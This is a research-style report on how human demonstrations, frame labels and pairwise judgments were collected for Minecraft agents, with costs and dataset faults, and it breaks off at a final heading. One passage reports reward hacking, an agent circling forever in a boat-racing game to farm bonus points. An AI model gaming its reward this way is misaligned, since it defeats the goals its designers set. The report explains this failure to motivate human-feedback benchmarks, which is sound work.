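# Human demonstrations, frame labels and pairwise judgments in Minecraft: how much was needed and what it cost

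## Minecraft tasks without a score, and how human input to them is counted

Minecraft is a video game set in a randomly generated world of cubic blocks. In survival mode, a player starts with nothing, breaks blocks to gather materials, and makes tools that can collect harder materials. The player turns logs into planks, uses the planks to make a crafting table and a wooden pickaxe, mines stone with the pickaxe, and can eventually get iron and diamond. This progression is optional. Players also keep animals, explore caves and build houses, and they decide for themselves when a house is finished.

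Machine learning researchers use Minecraft to train agents, which are programs that read the screen and choose which keys to press. Much of this training depends on people, who record themselves playing, answer questions about single images, or choose between two videos of agents playing. The best-documented cases are Video PreTraining (VPT) and the BASALT competitions of 2021 and 2022. VPT, which OpenAI published in 2022, is a method for learning from internet video with the help of a small set of paid recordings. The four BASALT tasks have no programmed score and rely on human judges.

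### What an agent sees and does

Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, gave their agents roughly the interface a person has. To save computation, they shrank the game picture from 640 by 360 pixels to 128 by 128, the smallest size at which they could still make out the menus. The picture includes the health and hunger bars, but the agent gets no coordinates or inventory list.

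At each step, the agent sets 20 on/off controls (walking, jumping, attacking, using an item, opening the inventory and so on) and moves the mouse, with 11 possible sizes of movement along each axis. The mouse turns the player's head or, when a menu is open, moves the cursor. The controls and mouse movements together allow $2^{20} \times 11^2$, or about 120 million, possible actions per step. Baker and colleagues reduced this number by dropping combinations that achieve nothing, such as forward with back, and by having the agent choose the mouse movement separately. That left one choice among 8,461 options, each of which includes whether the mouse moves, and a second choice among 121 mouse movements.

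The agent makes such a choice at every game step, 20 times a second. Later work has largely kept this interface. *GROW* (2026) uses the same 640 by 360 picture with the overlays left in, and *Training One Model to Master Cross-Level Agentic Actions via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) keeps the keyboard and mouse but divides mouse movement into 1,800 steps. The 2021 BASALT competition is an exception because its agents did not operate menus. The organisers converted the menu clicks in the human recordings into a format that suited the agents' simpler controls.

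Such fine control makes trial and error nearly hopeless. Baker and colleagues note that a player already facing a tree needs 60 consecutive attack actions, or three seconds of holding down the mouse button, to get one log. An agent that presses the button at random on half of all steps has a $(1/2)^{60}$ chance, about one in $10^{18}$, of pressing it on any given 60 steps in a row. That works out to an average wait of about 3.7 billion years of game time for the first log, even if the agent never looks away from the tree.

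Reinforcement learning adjusts an agent towards whatever earned it a numerical reward, and it does better than chance only once the agent has had some successes. Baker and colleagues tried it on an agent with random starting weights, rewarding every item on the way to a diamond pickaxe. The agent occasionally collected sticks by breaking leaves but never learned to collect logs reliably. It trained for about 14 billion frames, which works out to roughly 194,000 hours of game time. Earlier projects had made the problem easier with a lower frame rate and ready-made commands for attacking and crafting, and a few reached a diamond in about 0.1% of 15-minute attempts.

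### Diamonds and waterfalls

Diamond hunting is hard for an agent but easy to score, because a program can check the inventory. Baker and colleagues rewarded their agents for each item in the sequence, giving less for items needed in bulk and more for those near the end. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) tracks progress through twelve milestone items from log to diamond. Code that turns what an agent did into a number is called a reward function, and once someone has written it, it can score a million attempts without anybody watching.

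The BASALT organisers wanted tasks that nobody could easily write a score for. *NeurIPS 2021 Competition proposal* (Shah, Wild and colleagues, 2021) describes four such tasks, each in a paragraph of English. *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023), the dataset from the 2022 competition, includes the instructions that paid players received for the same tasks.

- FindCave: the agent starts on a plain and has to find a natural cave. Human players had three minutes and were not allowed to dig down from the surface.
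- MakeWaterfall: the agent starts among steep hills with two buckets of water, makes a waterfall and takes a scenic picture of it. Minecraft has no camera, so throwing a snowball or ending the episode stands in for the shutter.
- CreateVillageAnimalPen: the agent starts in a village, builds a pen next to a house and lures in a pair of animals of the same kind. It carries the fencing and the food. The village must come to no harm.
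- BuildVillageHouse: the agent builds a new house in the style of the village where it starts, again without harm to the village. Human players then gave a short tour, turning slowly to show the walls and roof.

Reward functions for these tasks are hard to write. A check for darkness and stone overhead would count a hole the agent had dug for itself as a cave. A program could check for flowing water, but "scenic" is a matter of taste. Village styles vary with the landscape, and the instructions for the house ask for slight deviations from the neighbouring buildings, so a block-by-block comparison would reward the wrong thing. Harm is even harder to specify, because the instructions list taking animals from existing pens, damaging houses or farms and attacking villagers only as examples. A reward function that penalised a fixed list of harms would not deter the agent from any others.

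Agents can learn to exploit omissions of this sort during training. *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that learned to circle forever in a boat-racing game, collecting bonus points and never finishing the race. The paper contrasts BASALT with its sister competition, MineRL Diamond, which also supplied human demonstrations but kept a fixed reward function. The demonstrations in MineRL Diamond helped an agent learn a known goal from less experience, whereas human input in BASALT also has to convey the goal.

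In the comments under *BASALT a benchmark for learning from human feedback*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one reader said he could imagine solving MakeWaterfall without any machine learning, given enough work. An organiser replied that the benchmark's rules allowed hand-written rewards as long as the code computed them from the picture and not from the game's internal state. The organiser added that the team had already dropped a couple of candidate tasks that looked vulnerable to hand-written solutions.

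KAIROS, the team that won in 2021, combined scripted routines with learned parts and scored 2.81 on the waterfall task, where the next best team scored 0.21 (the scale is relative to the other entries). The top-ranked algorithm in 2022, GoUp, also relied on a human breakdown of each task. According to Milani and colleagues, it created waterfalls at a rate closer to that of human players but did poorly at choosing a good location and taking a good picture. So rules can make a waterfall, but the scenic part, which was the reason for including the task, remained unsolved. In the 2022 judging, no algorithm outperformed the human players on any of the qualities the judges rated.

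### Three kinds of human input

A demonstration is a recording of a person playing, with the screen image and the keyboard and mouse actions at every step. In a typical demonstration for FindCave, a player walks across the plain for about a minute, enters a cave and quits the game. The software records every key press during play, so each frame (one screen image with its game step) already has an action label.

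VPT and KAIROS both used frame labels, for which a person classifies what a single image shows but doesn't specify which key an agent should press. For VPT, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, earned one cent per image for sorting screenshots from internet videos into three categories: clean survival-mode play, survival-mode play with an overlay such as a channel logo or the narrator's face, and neither. KAIROS used about 82,000 images labelled with twelve classes, including caves, water and animals, so that its agent could recognise where it was.

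In a pairwise judgment, a person watches two videos of agents attempting the same task and chooses the better one. In the 2022 competition, both videos started from the same spot in the same world. The judge picked left, right or a draw, and gave a reason. One judge of the animal-pen task preferred the left player because the right one "did nothing and still behaved like a bot". The TrueSkill rating system turned these choices into a ranking.

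### Learning by imitation

The simplest way to use a demonstration is behavioural cloning: train the agent to predict what the demonstrator did next, given what has been on screen so far. Let $o_t$ be the image at step $t$, $a_t$ the demonstrator's action, and $\pi_\theta$ the agent, a neural network with adjustable weights $\theta$ that assigns a probability to every possible action. Training looks for weights that make this sum small:

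$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_1, \dots, o_t)$$

This is the negative log-likelihood of the demonstrator's actions. If the agent gave 90% probability to the action the person took, that step adds about 0.1 to the loss. If it gave 1%, the step adds 4.6. Baker and colleagues train on the same expression, but for internet video the actions $a_t$ are predicted by another model. The formula contains no reward, so behavioural cloning works for tasks that have none. It also avoids the exploration problem, because the person in the recording has already found the wood.

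The weakness of this training is that every step counts the same. Demonstrations of MakeWaterfall last 84 seconds on average, or 1,680 frames. Suppose the decisive click that pours the water takes one frame, and the agent gives that click a probability of 1%. Averaged over the recording, the loss from this mistake works out to less than 0.003 per frame, so correcting it barely lowers the total. Something like this seems to have happened to the example agent that Shah and colleagues supplied with the 2021 proposal. It learned to walk up to waterfalls but usually did not make any. They presume this is because placing water is such a tiny fraction of what the demonstrators did.

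A low loss is weak evidence that an agent plays well. Baker and colleagues found that a lower loss did not consistently mean better performance, and they also report what their agents collected and crafted in an hour of play.

### Hours, frames, episodes, judgments and dollars

At 20 steps a second, an hour of play is 20 × 3,600 = 72,000 frames. This matches the size of the BEDD demonstrations, which Milani and colleagues give as both 26 million image-action pairs and 361 hours (26 million ÷ 72,000 ≈ 361).

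An episode is one attempt at a task from start to finish, and its length depends on the task. In BEDD, FindCave episodes average 60 seconds and BuildVillageHouse episodes average 391 seconds, or 1,200 and 7,820 frames (calculations). So 91 hours of cave-finding contain 5,466 episodes, while 85 hours of house-building contain only 778. The number of videos is a less reliable measure than hours or episodes, because the recorder starts a new file every five minutes, and the 778 house-building episodes fill 1,399 files.

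BEDD contains 3,049 pairwise judgments as defined above, counting each judge's overall verdict on a pair of videos as one. Judges also answered narrower questions, such as which player moved more efficiently, and including those answers brings the total to 27,905.

Dollar figures depend on how people were paid and what the total includes. OpenAI paid one cent per image and estimated five seconds per label, which works out to $7.20 an hour. Labelling took under three seconds per image in an internal trial. At that speed, the same price would work out to more than $12 an hour. Half of what OpenAI spent on the labelling went to Amazon in fees.

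The word "hours" causes the most confusion because papers use it for different things. The table shows what one hour yields, calculated from figures from Baker and colleagues and Milani and colleagues.

| One hour of | Yields | Actions recorded? |
|---|---|---|
| Play by a paid contractor | 72,000 frames | Yes, at every frame |
| Labelling single images, at 5 seconds each | 720 frame labels | No |
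| Judging pairs of videos | About 11 judgments | No |
| Raw video from the internet | About 16 minutes of clean survival play | No |

An hour spent comparing attempts produced a handful of judgments about which was better, but no record of what either player should have pressed. An hour of contractor play took the same working time and recorded every key, but included no comparison between good and poor attempts. OpenAI also used internet video, which required no playing time from its contractors. It found about 270,000 hours of video, of which about 70,000 remained after filtering. A model trained on 1,962 hours of contractor play then inferred the players' actions in the filtered video. The 70,000 hours and the 1,962 hours are both part of the data behind VPT's main agent, but only the 1,962 hours are recorded demonstrations.

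## Who records demonstrations, how, and at what price

Some teams building large Minecraft datasets hire players by the hour and tell them what to do, as with VPT and the 2022 BASALT competition. Others open a server to the public and record whoever volunteers, as with MineRL, a 2019 dataset, and PLAICraft, which is still growing.

### A public server that stored packets

When someone plays Minecraft on a server, their copy of the game and the server constantly exchange small messages called packets about what the player does and how the world changes. *MineRL* (Guss, Houghton and colleagues, 2019) stored these packets instead of video. Players found the project on ordinary Minecraft server lists, consented on a web page, and installed a plugin that sent their packets to the researchers.

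To make training data, Guss and colleagues replay the packets in the game and capture the picture and the actions at each step. After a session has been played, they can still change how it looks, whereas someone who records video has to settle this before the player starts. They published the dataset in four versions, at two image sizes (64 by 64 and 192 by 256 pixels) and with either standard or simplified textures. They could also move the camera or change the lighting in the same way.

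When players joined, they could choose to follow a compass to a goal, chop down trees, or try to obtain an iron pickaxe, a diamond, cooked meat or a bed. A program scored these six tasks, and players earned in-game currency in proportion to their score. They could also play ordinary survival mode, where they earned currency for time played because Guss and colleagues did not want to push them towards a particular goal. The researchers describe no other payment, and they expected the collection to keep growing at no additional cost.

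They report that the dataset has more than 500 hours of recordings and more than 60 million pairs of game state and action. At 20 steps a second, 500 hours would give only 36 million pairs, and 60 million pairs would take 833 hours (calculations). The gap doesn't come from adding up the dataset's four versions, because each version has more than 60 million pairs. Both figures are minimums, so a total above 833 hours would satisfy them, but "at least 500 hours" is the safer description. The recordings come from 1,002 player sessions, so the average session lasted about half an hour or more (calculation).

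The team defined expert play on each task by the average time taken by players with at least five years of Minecraft experience. Most of the demonstrations reached that level, and beginners and intermediate players supplied the rest. Recordings of the set tasks include the score and counts of deaths and idle steps, so users can filter for good play.

### Twenty dollars an hour

OpenAI hired the players for VPT through Upwork, a marketplace for freelance work. It offered $20 per hour of gameplay, before Upwork's fees and taxes, and required no Minecraft experience. Baker and colleagues accepted applications for a day, then picked ten applicants at random. Later, when they needed more recordings and some contractors wanted to stop, they hired more people from the same pool and took referrals from current contractors.

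The contractors played on a modified copy of Minecraft with the same game engine that the agents would use. It locked the window size, brightness and other graphics settings. At every game step it shrank the picture to 640 by 360 pixels for the video file and wrote the player's actions to a text file. Every five minutes it uploaded both files with a saved copy of the game state. Recording video directly is simpler than re-rendering packets, but it leaves later users with one picture size. Each contractor had a separate storage folder, so nobody could damage anyone else's recordings, and a random alias like "grumpy-amethyst-chipmunk", which let OpenAI publish the files without names.

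At first the contractors had no task beyond "play the survival mode of Minecraft like you normally would". OpenAI wanted the recordings for its inverse dynamics model, which infers a player's actions from video, and any play with recorded actions was suitable for that. The requests became more specific as the project went on. Baker and colleagues published many of them alongside the recordings:

- Early game: at least half of what each contractor uploaded should come from the first 30 minutes of a game. For every hour in an old world, the team wanted two half-hour sessions in new ones.
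- Tree chopping: contractors should start the recorder under a special username and spend most of that session chopping. The person who wrote this request had tried it for 15 minutes, admitted that it gets boring quickly, and asked for only "a little bit".
- A house from scratch: contractors should build a simple house in 10 to 15 minutes, mainly from wood, dirt and sand, and describe aloud what they were doing.
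- A house from supplied materials: the game handed out a random selection of planks, doors, fences and ornaments. Contractors should spend most of their ten minutes placing blocks, since placing seemed harder to learn than collecting.
- A diamond pickaxe in 20 minutes: contractors should not go looking for villages or use glitches. Time in menus did not count. These recordings gave the team its figures for how long the task takes a person.

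The published prompts do not fully record what each contractor knew. Contractors asked questions as they worked, and a clarification given in response to one contractor could change how another played. Baker and colleagues considered it impractical to reconstruct every contractor's understanding of every task.

OpenAI paid contractors about $160,000 over the whole project. About $90,000 of that went on the roughly 4,500 hours of recordings used for the published results. The remaining $70,000, or 44% of the total (calculation), was spent on recordings that the team did not use, partly because the recorder had bugs and partly because the team dropped the ideas they were meant for. Baker and colleagues don't say how much was lost to each cause. The table breaks down the spending, and its calculated hours assume the standard wage throughout.

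| Recordings | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training the inverse dynamics model | 1,962 | About $40,000 |
| House building from scratch | About 420 | About $8,000 |
| Other recordings behind the published results, including those for timing human play | About 2,100 (calculation) | About $42,000 (calculation) |
| Recordings the team did not use | About 3,500 (calculation) | About $70,000 (calculation) |

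If the whole $160,000 is spread over the 4,500 hours that OpenAI used, each of those hours cost about $36 (calculation). That is probably a better guide than $20 for a team that has to write its own recorder and doesn't yet know which recordings it needs. The 44% was not all waste, because some of it paid for experiments that might have worked. A team that only wanted to repeat VPT would not have to pay for those experiments again.

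### The price of a cave and a house

The first BASALT competition gave entrants far less data. AIcrowd (2021), which hosted it, offered 40 to 80 demonstrations of each task, some longer than an agent's time limit. Not all the demonstrations completed the task, according to *Learning Mobile Manipulation* (2022). The organisers used MineRL's recording infrastructure. According to the proposal by Shah and colleagues, the organisers stored the image at each step along with details of the game state, such as the player's inventory, health and distance to objectives.

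Four tasks with 40 to 80 demonstrations each make 160 to 320 demonstrations. If they had been as long as the ones in 2022, they would total 7 to 15 hours of play, worth roughly $145 to $290 at $20 an hour (calculations). Players' time was therefore probably not the main obstacle to a bigger dataset. Setting up the recording took more work. The organisers said on AIcrowd's competition page that their setup was too complex to publish, and suggested that teams write their own simple keyboard and mouse interface.

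OpenAI sponsored the BASALT demonstrations, which 20 contractors recorded between April and July 2022 at $20 an hour. The recorder already existed, and all 20 contractors had worked on other Minecraft datasets. They had answered an Upwork advertisement much like VPT's, but it asked for native-level English and a microphone because the original job included narration, which BASALT did not need. The advertisement did not require Minecraft experience, but Milani and colleagues report that people without it did not continue. Three members of the BASALT team also recorded demonstrations.

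For each task, contractors got a written description, a time limit and a link to an example video. The description also clarified small points. For example, contractors building an animal pen were allowed to kill an animal of the wrong kind that had wandered in, and those building a house were allowed to break misplaced blocks and level the ground. Contractors had to end every attempt themselves by saving and quitting to the title screen, so the recordings show when a person considers the task finished. This matters because agents also have to decide when to stop.

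The next table gives the size of the 2022 collection, as Milani and colleagues report it, and a price per episode calculated at $20 an hour.

| Task | Time limit | Videos | Episodes | Hours | Average episode | Ended by the player | Price per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FindCave | 3 min | 5,466 | 5,466 | 91 | 60 s | 93% | $0.33 |
| MakeWaterfall | 5 min | 4,230 | 4,176 | 97 | 84 s | 98% | $0.47 |
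| CreateVillageAnimalPen | 5 min | 2,833 | 2,708 | 89 | 119 s | 95% | $0.66 |
| BuildVillageHouse | 12 min | 1,399 | 778 | 85 | 391 s | 92% | $2.17 |
| All tasks | | 13,928 | 13,128 | 361 | 99 s | 95% | $0.55 |

The seventh column, which Milani and colleagues label the success rate, is the share of attempts in which the player neither died nor ran out of time, though nobody checked every cave and house.

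A house demonstration costs about six and a half times as much as a cave demonstration. Recording as many house demonstrations as the 5,466 for caves would have taken about 594 hours and cost about $11,900 (calculations), more than the project had for all four tasks together.

They had allocated $10,000. At the standard wage, all 361 hours, including the team members' own play, come to $7,220 (calculation). The rest may have gone unspent, or it may have paid for discarded attempts or time between episodes. If the contractors received the full $10,000 for these recordings, and the extra is spread evenly over the hours, a cave demonstration cost about $0.46 and a house demonstration about $3.00 (calculations). Paying for the time a new world takes to load would add proportionally more to the cost of a cave demonstration, because the wait occurs once per episode and a cave takes only a minute.

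*Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023), an account of the competition, reports over 600 hours of demonstrations. The lower figure is more credible because it agrees with the frame count and with the number and average length of the episodes. Also, 600 hours would have cost $12,000 at the contractors' wage (calculation), so the allocation would have covered them only if team members had recorded at least 100 of those hours without pay.

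Even at 361 hours, the 2022 entrants had 41 to 82 times as many demonstrations as the 2021 entrants (calculation). But outside teams could not easily add to the set, because the modified game used to record it was closed source.

### Eighteen thousand volunteers

*PLAICraft* (He, Weilbach and colleagues, 2025) went back to volunteers, who didn't have to install anything. A player logs in on a web page, and a rented computer in one of Amazon's data centres runs the game and streams it to the browser. The same computer records the picture, the game's sound, the player's microphone, the mouse and the keyboard, all with timestamps accurate to the millisecond. If the player leaves the game window, the session ends and the recording uploads.

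PLAICraft's content also differs from that of the other collections. Everyone plays in one shared world, which had run for two years without a reset when He and colleagues last described it. Players have no assigned task, keep their belongings between sessions and can talk to anyone nearby. The recordings include conversations, players trading help, a base that about ten people built over a year, and theft and vandalism. The video runs at 30 frames a second, compared with 20 in the other datasets, so an hour of PLAICraft contains 108,000 frames (calculation). This makes hours a better measure than frames for comparing its size with theirs.

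The researchers describe hiring players as financially impractical. They advertised with posters, Google ads, and videos on YouTube and TikTok, and worked with well-known Minecraft YouTubers. They offered players free Minecraft with enhanced graphics on any computer. Sign-ups were slow until the publicity reached a school or an online group, then surged. Some university courses gave students credit for playing a set number of hours, but most of those students were beginners and did not play for long. Members of the project team added several hundred hours and helped organise groups.

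Since the project is about social play, it also rewards conversation. Software transcribes players' conversations, a language model rates them, and players who talk more and better get extra time to play alone.

In a 2026 revision of the paper, He and colleagues report more than 13,300 hours of play from 18,117 people. At the wage OpenAI paid, that much play would have cost about $266,000 (calculation). But the median participant recorded a single session of about four minutes, and 85% played for less than half an hour in total. The team released only the recordings of people who had played for at least five hours, which left 232 players, 9,259 sessions and 5,525 hours. These players made up about 1.3% of the participants but supplied 42% of the hours, an average of 24 hours each (calculations).

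Wages for the released hours would have come to about $110,500 (calculation). Instead of paying wages, the project rents a separate machine for every active player, pays for advertising, and has moderators watching the server around the clock. These expenses also cover the thousands of people who leave after a few minutes, whereas OpenAI paid contractors only for hours of play.

Like PLAICraft, MineRL was a volunteer project. Its players earned in-game currency, according to Guss and colleagues, although a comparison of datasets by He and colleagues lists them as a paid crowd.

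### Contractors, volunteers and crowd workers

The main benefit of paying contractors is being able to tell them what to record. OpenAI could ask its contractors to build houses without stone for a week, or to start a new world every half hour, and they would update the recorder and do it. The BASALT organisers requested four unusual tasks and received about 90 hours of each. PLAICraft could not collect specific tasks on request under its present rules. Its recordings may well include waterfalls, but someone would have to search for them, and few would end with the player taking a scenic picture, as the BASALT waterfall task requires.

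MineRL shows that volunteers will accept set tasks if the game rewards them. But its rewards depended on a score, and the BASALT tasks have no score. The server could reward time played instead, as it did in survival mode, but then players would get the same reward for wandering as for building. Hourly wages have the same weakness. The paid projects made up for it because contractors could ask what the team meant, and the team could decide whom to keep on.

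That relationship works with 20 people but would be hard to maintain with 18,000. In a small group, however, one person's habits or misreading of the instructions can affect dozens of recordings. Volunteers bring more variety. They also do things that nobody would think to request, such as forming rival teams or tending a shared base for months, and a project on cooperation or long-term memory needs this kind of play.

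He and colleagues argue that volunteers have more experience of the game than paid crowd workers and play more naturally. Their volunteers choose what to do, so the claim about natural play is plausible. The evidence from these projects suggests that experience depends more on which players stay than on whether they are paid. Inexperienced contractors dropped out of the group that recorded BASALT, and the students who joined PLAICraft for course credit soon stopped too. A team that keeps only long-serving players will therefore have mostly competent ones, however it recruits them.

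The crowd workers in VPT and BASALT did browser jobs that took seconds or minutes and required neither playing Minecraft nor installing anything. A platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk can supply many workers for such jobs quickly, and a researcher can buy a few cents' worth of work from each. The platform is a poor fit for recording play if a cave episode is worth 33 cents and every worker must first install Java and a modified game, learn the task and wait for uploads.

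The IGLU competitions used crowd-sourced building sessions, but their task was narrower than open Minecraft play. Agents had to learn to build structures from descriptions in ordinary language. Crowd-sourcing full Minecraft play is now technically easier than it was. In 2021, AIcrowd warned entrants that contractors might find it hard to play well over a remote connection. PLAICraft has since recorded thousands of hours of remote play, although players far from its data centres may notice a lag. A researcher could now send a crowd worker a link to a ready-made game, but would still have to explain the task to each new worker and check the result.

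## Faults in recorded demonstrations and their repair

### Doing nothing

The most common action in human Minecraft play is the null action, in which the player presses no key and leaves the mouse still. Baker and colleagues found that people take it at 35% of all steps, because they are waiting for something in the game to finish, pausing between actions or fetching a glass of water. Early in the VPT project, agents trained by behavioural cloning often took null actions at more than 95% of steps.

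Baker and colleagues don't explain how 35% became 95%. One plausible cause is that null actions lead to more null actions. While a player is away from the keyboard, the screen barely changes and doesn't show when the break will end. An agent trained on such stretches tends to predict another null action when it sees a still screen, and doing nothing keeps the screen still.

To fix this, the team deleted frames with null actions before training. They compared four versions of the data:

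- every null frame left in
- every null frame removed
- only runs of 3 or more null frames removed (0.15 seconds or longer)
- only runs of 21 or more null frames removed (just over a second or longer)

Filtering generally helped and raised all the crafting rates. Removing runs of three or more null frames worked slightly better than the other two filters. The largest VPT models did not use this filter, because early tests had favoured removing every null frame. The team had already trained those models when further tuning changed the result, and it lacked the resources to repeat everything. Baker and colleagues suggest the three-frame rule for future work. Because they ran each training experiment only once, the evidence for filtering is stronger than the evidence for that exact threshold.

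Short pauses may be worth keeping because some of them are part of an action. In a Minecraft menu, a double click gathers all items of one kind into a single stack, and the game reads it as press, release, press. If the mouse is still, the release is a null frame. Deleting it leaves two presses in a row, which looks the same as holding the button down. This could explain why removing every null frame gave slightly worse results, though Baker and colleagues did not test it.

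Agents of an earlier VPT design, which chose each key independently, took many null actions even after filtering had removed all of them from the training data. Suppose that people in some situation walk forward and attack half the time, and step left and drop an item the other half. The best such an agent can do is press each of the four keys with 50% probability, so it presses none of them one time in 16 (calculation). The later design, which chooses a whole combination of controls at once, took far fewer null actions.

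Milani and colleagues followed VPT's example and removed null actions in the training code that they published with BEDD.

### One click in 1,680 frames

The recordings contain too many null actions. They also contain too few examples of the click that pours water in MakeWaterfall, which probably explains why the 2021 baseline from Shah and colleagues seldom made a waterfall.

To see how little the click weighs, take an average BEDD waterfall episode of 1,680 frames. Suppose an agent gives the pouring click a probability of 1%, and training raises this to 50%. The loss, summed over the episode, falls by about 3.9. The agent can get the same reduction by raising the probability of the correct action at each of the other 1,679 frames from 90% to 90.21%:

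$$\ln\frac{0.50}{0.01} \approx 3.9 \approx 1679 \times \ln\frac{0.9021}{0.9000}$$

In other words, a barely noticeable improvement in predicting how people walk counts as much as learning to pour.

Null-action filtering helps a little. If waterfall players are idle 35% of the time, like the players in VPT, removing their null frames leaves about 1,090 frames per episode and raises the click's share of frames from 0.06% to 0.09% (calculations).

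A more direct repair would give extra weight to the decisive click, but a program first has to find it. The right mouse button both pours water and places blocks, and Milani and colleagues count 20 to 40 right-clicks in a typical waterfall episode. Extra weight on all of them would probably teach the agent mostly to place blocks. OpenAI's recorder logs how often a player has used each item, which would identify the click that poured the water. But Baker and colleagues note that the action files given to the 2022 entrants left out information prohibited by the competition rules. That information probably included these counts.

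The successful BASALT teams worked around the problem. KAIROS and GoUp relied on human knowledge of the steps in each task. UniTeam, which came second in 2022, searched the demonstrations for the moment most like the agent's current situation and copied what the player did there. Such an agent can copy a click that appears only once in a recording. The judges ranked UniTeam above the cloning baseline overall, but the ranking doesn't show how much of the difference came from rare actions.

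### Players who did not stop

Some BASALT contractors did not follow the instruction to quit once they had finished a task. In 67 FindCave episodes, one contractor found a cave, explored it and then left to look for others. In several MakeWaterfall episodes, the player finished the waterfall and stared at it for three minutes until time ran out.

These episodes matter because an agent has to learn when to stop from very few frames. Quitting takes one frame per episode, so it is as rare as pouring water. VPT's earlier training does not include quitting either, because the Escape key is not among a VPT agent's 20 controls. An agent built on VPT therefore has to learn to quit from the BASALT recordings, unless its designers script the ending.

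Behavioural cloning in effect estimates how often people quit when the screen shows, for example, the inside of a cave. Every extra frame in which a player stays in a cave lowers that estimate. The real times spent in caves are unknown, but suppose players quit after one second in the roughly 5,080 cave episodes they ended by hand, while the contractor who carried on spent a minute inside caves in each of the 67 episodes. Those 67 episodes would make up only 1.2% of all cave episodes but supply 44% of the cave frames, and they would lower the agent's estimated chance of quitting at any given cave frame from 5% to 2.8% (calculations).

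Filtering out null actions would remove most of the staring if the player left the controls alone, but it would not help with the cave explorer, who kept moving.

BEDD's 95% success rate counts an episode as a success if the player ended it by hand, so it doesn't measure how well players did the tasks. Milani and colleagues describe odd episodes that show the difference between ending an episode and doing the task well.

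| What happened | Counts as a success | Player did the task |
|---|---|---|
| Player pressed Escape within two seconds, probably by accident | Yes | Apparently not |
| Player found a cave and quit within three seconds | Yes | Yes |
| Player found a cave, then kept exploring | No | Yes, except for quitting |
| Player finished a waterfall, then stared at it until time ran out | No | Yes, except for quitting |
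| Player fell into a ravine and died within five seconds | No | No |

The measure is still useful for teaching an agent to stop. Milani and colleagues published a list of episodes for each task, with the number of steps and whether the player ended the episode with Escape. Keeping only the episodes tagged as ending with Escape removes about 660 of the 13,128 (calculation), including those where the player kept going. The episode that ended with an accidental Escape press would remain. Requiring a minimum length of three seconds would remove it, but would also remove the episode in which a player really did find a cave that fast.

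Milani and colleagues estimate that odd episodes number in the tens and make up less than 1% of the dataset. They believe so few would not influence training, but still recommend removing or checking them. The 67 cave episodes fit this estimate for the whole dataset but exceed 1% of the episodes for the cave task.

The estimate also depends on how the team looked for faulty episodes. They did not check every recording, but sorted episodes by various measures and inspected the extremes. This method is likely to catch a two-second cave search but likely to miss an ugly house that took the usual six and a half minutes. The true share of badly done tasks could therefore be well above 1%. The team released the data as collected, with a list of suspect episodes for users who want to clean it.

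### Where one episode ends

The recorder saved episodes in five-minute files, so some of the longer ones were split. This never affected FindCave, which had a three-minute limit. Waterfall and animal-pen episodes sometimes overran their five-minute limit by up to three seconds, which left a tiny second file. A house episode could fill three files.

If a training program treats each file as a separate episode, some episodes will begin with a half-built house and others will stop before the player has finished. Any method that learns from how episodes end would then learn from the recorder's cuts as if the player had decided to stop there. This would happen often, since there are 621 more house files than house episodes (calculation).

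Rejoining the files was hard because different episodes sometimes shared the same file ID, and the times in the file names were not exactly five minutes apart. The Escape key also closes the inventory, so pressing it does not always end an episode. Loading screens were an unreliable sign of a new episode too, because a few recordings had lost their first five minutes.

Milani and colleagues treated two files as part of the same episode if the first was exactly five minutes long, the player did not press Escape in it while no menu was open, and both had the same ID. They looked at the first frames of all the resulting videos and found an error rate below 1%. Their published episode lists use this rule.

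OpenAI's house-building recordings have a different problem with endings. The instructions let contractors continue until sunrise, at 20 minutes, but the recorder had a timer that stopped play after 10. Baker and colleagues say they fixed the timer only in a later version of the recorder, after contractors had moved on to building houses from supplied materials. Until then, it occasionally cut sessions short, so some recordings end before the player had finished.

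### Actions that do not match the picture

Behavioural cloning needs each image paired with the right action. If the actions are half a second late, the agent learns to press each key ten frames after it should. The video can look perfect and the action log complete, so nobody would notice the fault by checking only one of them.

The release notes in *[Announcement] MineRL 0.2.0 + Baselines! UPDATE FOR FIXED DATA* list a fix for a "massive issue with data alignment" in the early MineRL dataset, but don't give the size of the error. The new version also corrected impossible camera angles and crafting actions, a compass reading that was never positive, and rewards that appeared when a player opened a furnace. It removed extra frames after a player completed a task, and most of the opening frames that showed the player being teleported into place.

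In *Dataset manipulations*, a thread on AIcrowd's forum, a MineRL user wanted to cut every episode after its last reward. Someone replied that such filtering was valid and offered to let users exclude recordings through the official loading software. BASALT users can't make the same cut automatically because their tasks have no reward to mark when the player succeeded.

Sometimes most of the action log is missing. Milani and colleagues found a cave video of more than three minutes with actions for only 20 seconds. A user reported a larger case in MineRL in *Question about the MineRLObtainDiamondVectorObf-v0's record v3_quiet_mandarin_orange_ghoul-13_257-145846*. The video had 145,590 frames, about two hours of play, but only 11,546 actions, or less than ten minutes' worth (calculation). The user asked where in the video the actions began. Someone replied that the recording was probably corrupt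 and best ignored. MineRL's loader had a list of recordings to skip, but this one was not on it, and the person replying warned that the list might not catch files with newer names.

The VPT recordings have gaps too. Network errors kept some five-minute segments from arriving, and OpenAI left these out of its index. Users later found that some indexed files were also missing. Ecosyste.ms' *openai/Video-Pre-Training issues and pull requests* lists an open bug report about "404 errors", the message a web server returns when it can't find a file.

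About 16% of the recordings selected for a later conversion of one part of the VPT data were unusable (calculation): 1,011 returned 404 errors and 29 had invalid action files. The conversion, published on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, contains the other 5,460. These recordings have 30.1 million frames but only 28.2 million matched actions, so about 6% of the frames, or 27 hours of video, have no matched action (calculations). The makers of the conversion published lists of the files they skipped, so other users don't have to search for them.

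OpenAI fixed several errors in its recorder during the project. An early version scaled mouse movements incorrectly on Macs when a menu was open, which would have affected crafting in particular. Another update fixed an error that caused the recorder to store mouse and keyboard input as empty. Contractors were not supposed to open Minecraft's debug overlay, which covers part of the picture with text, but Baker and colleagues warn that some may have done so.

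Loading software can skip data even when the files are sound. MineRL's *Downloading and Sampling The Dataset* warns that an older MineRL function can leave out a substantial part of the dataset during a pass, and recommends a replacement.

### Differences between the player's game and the agent's

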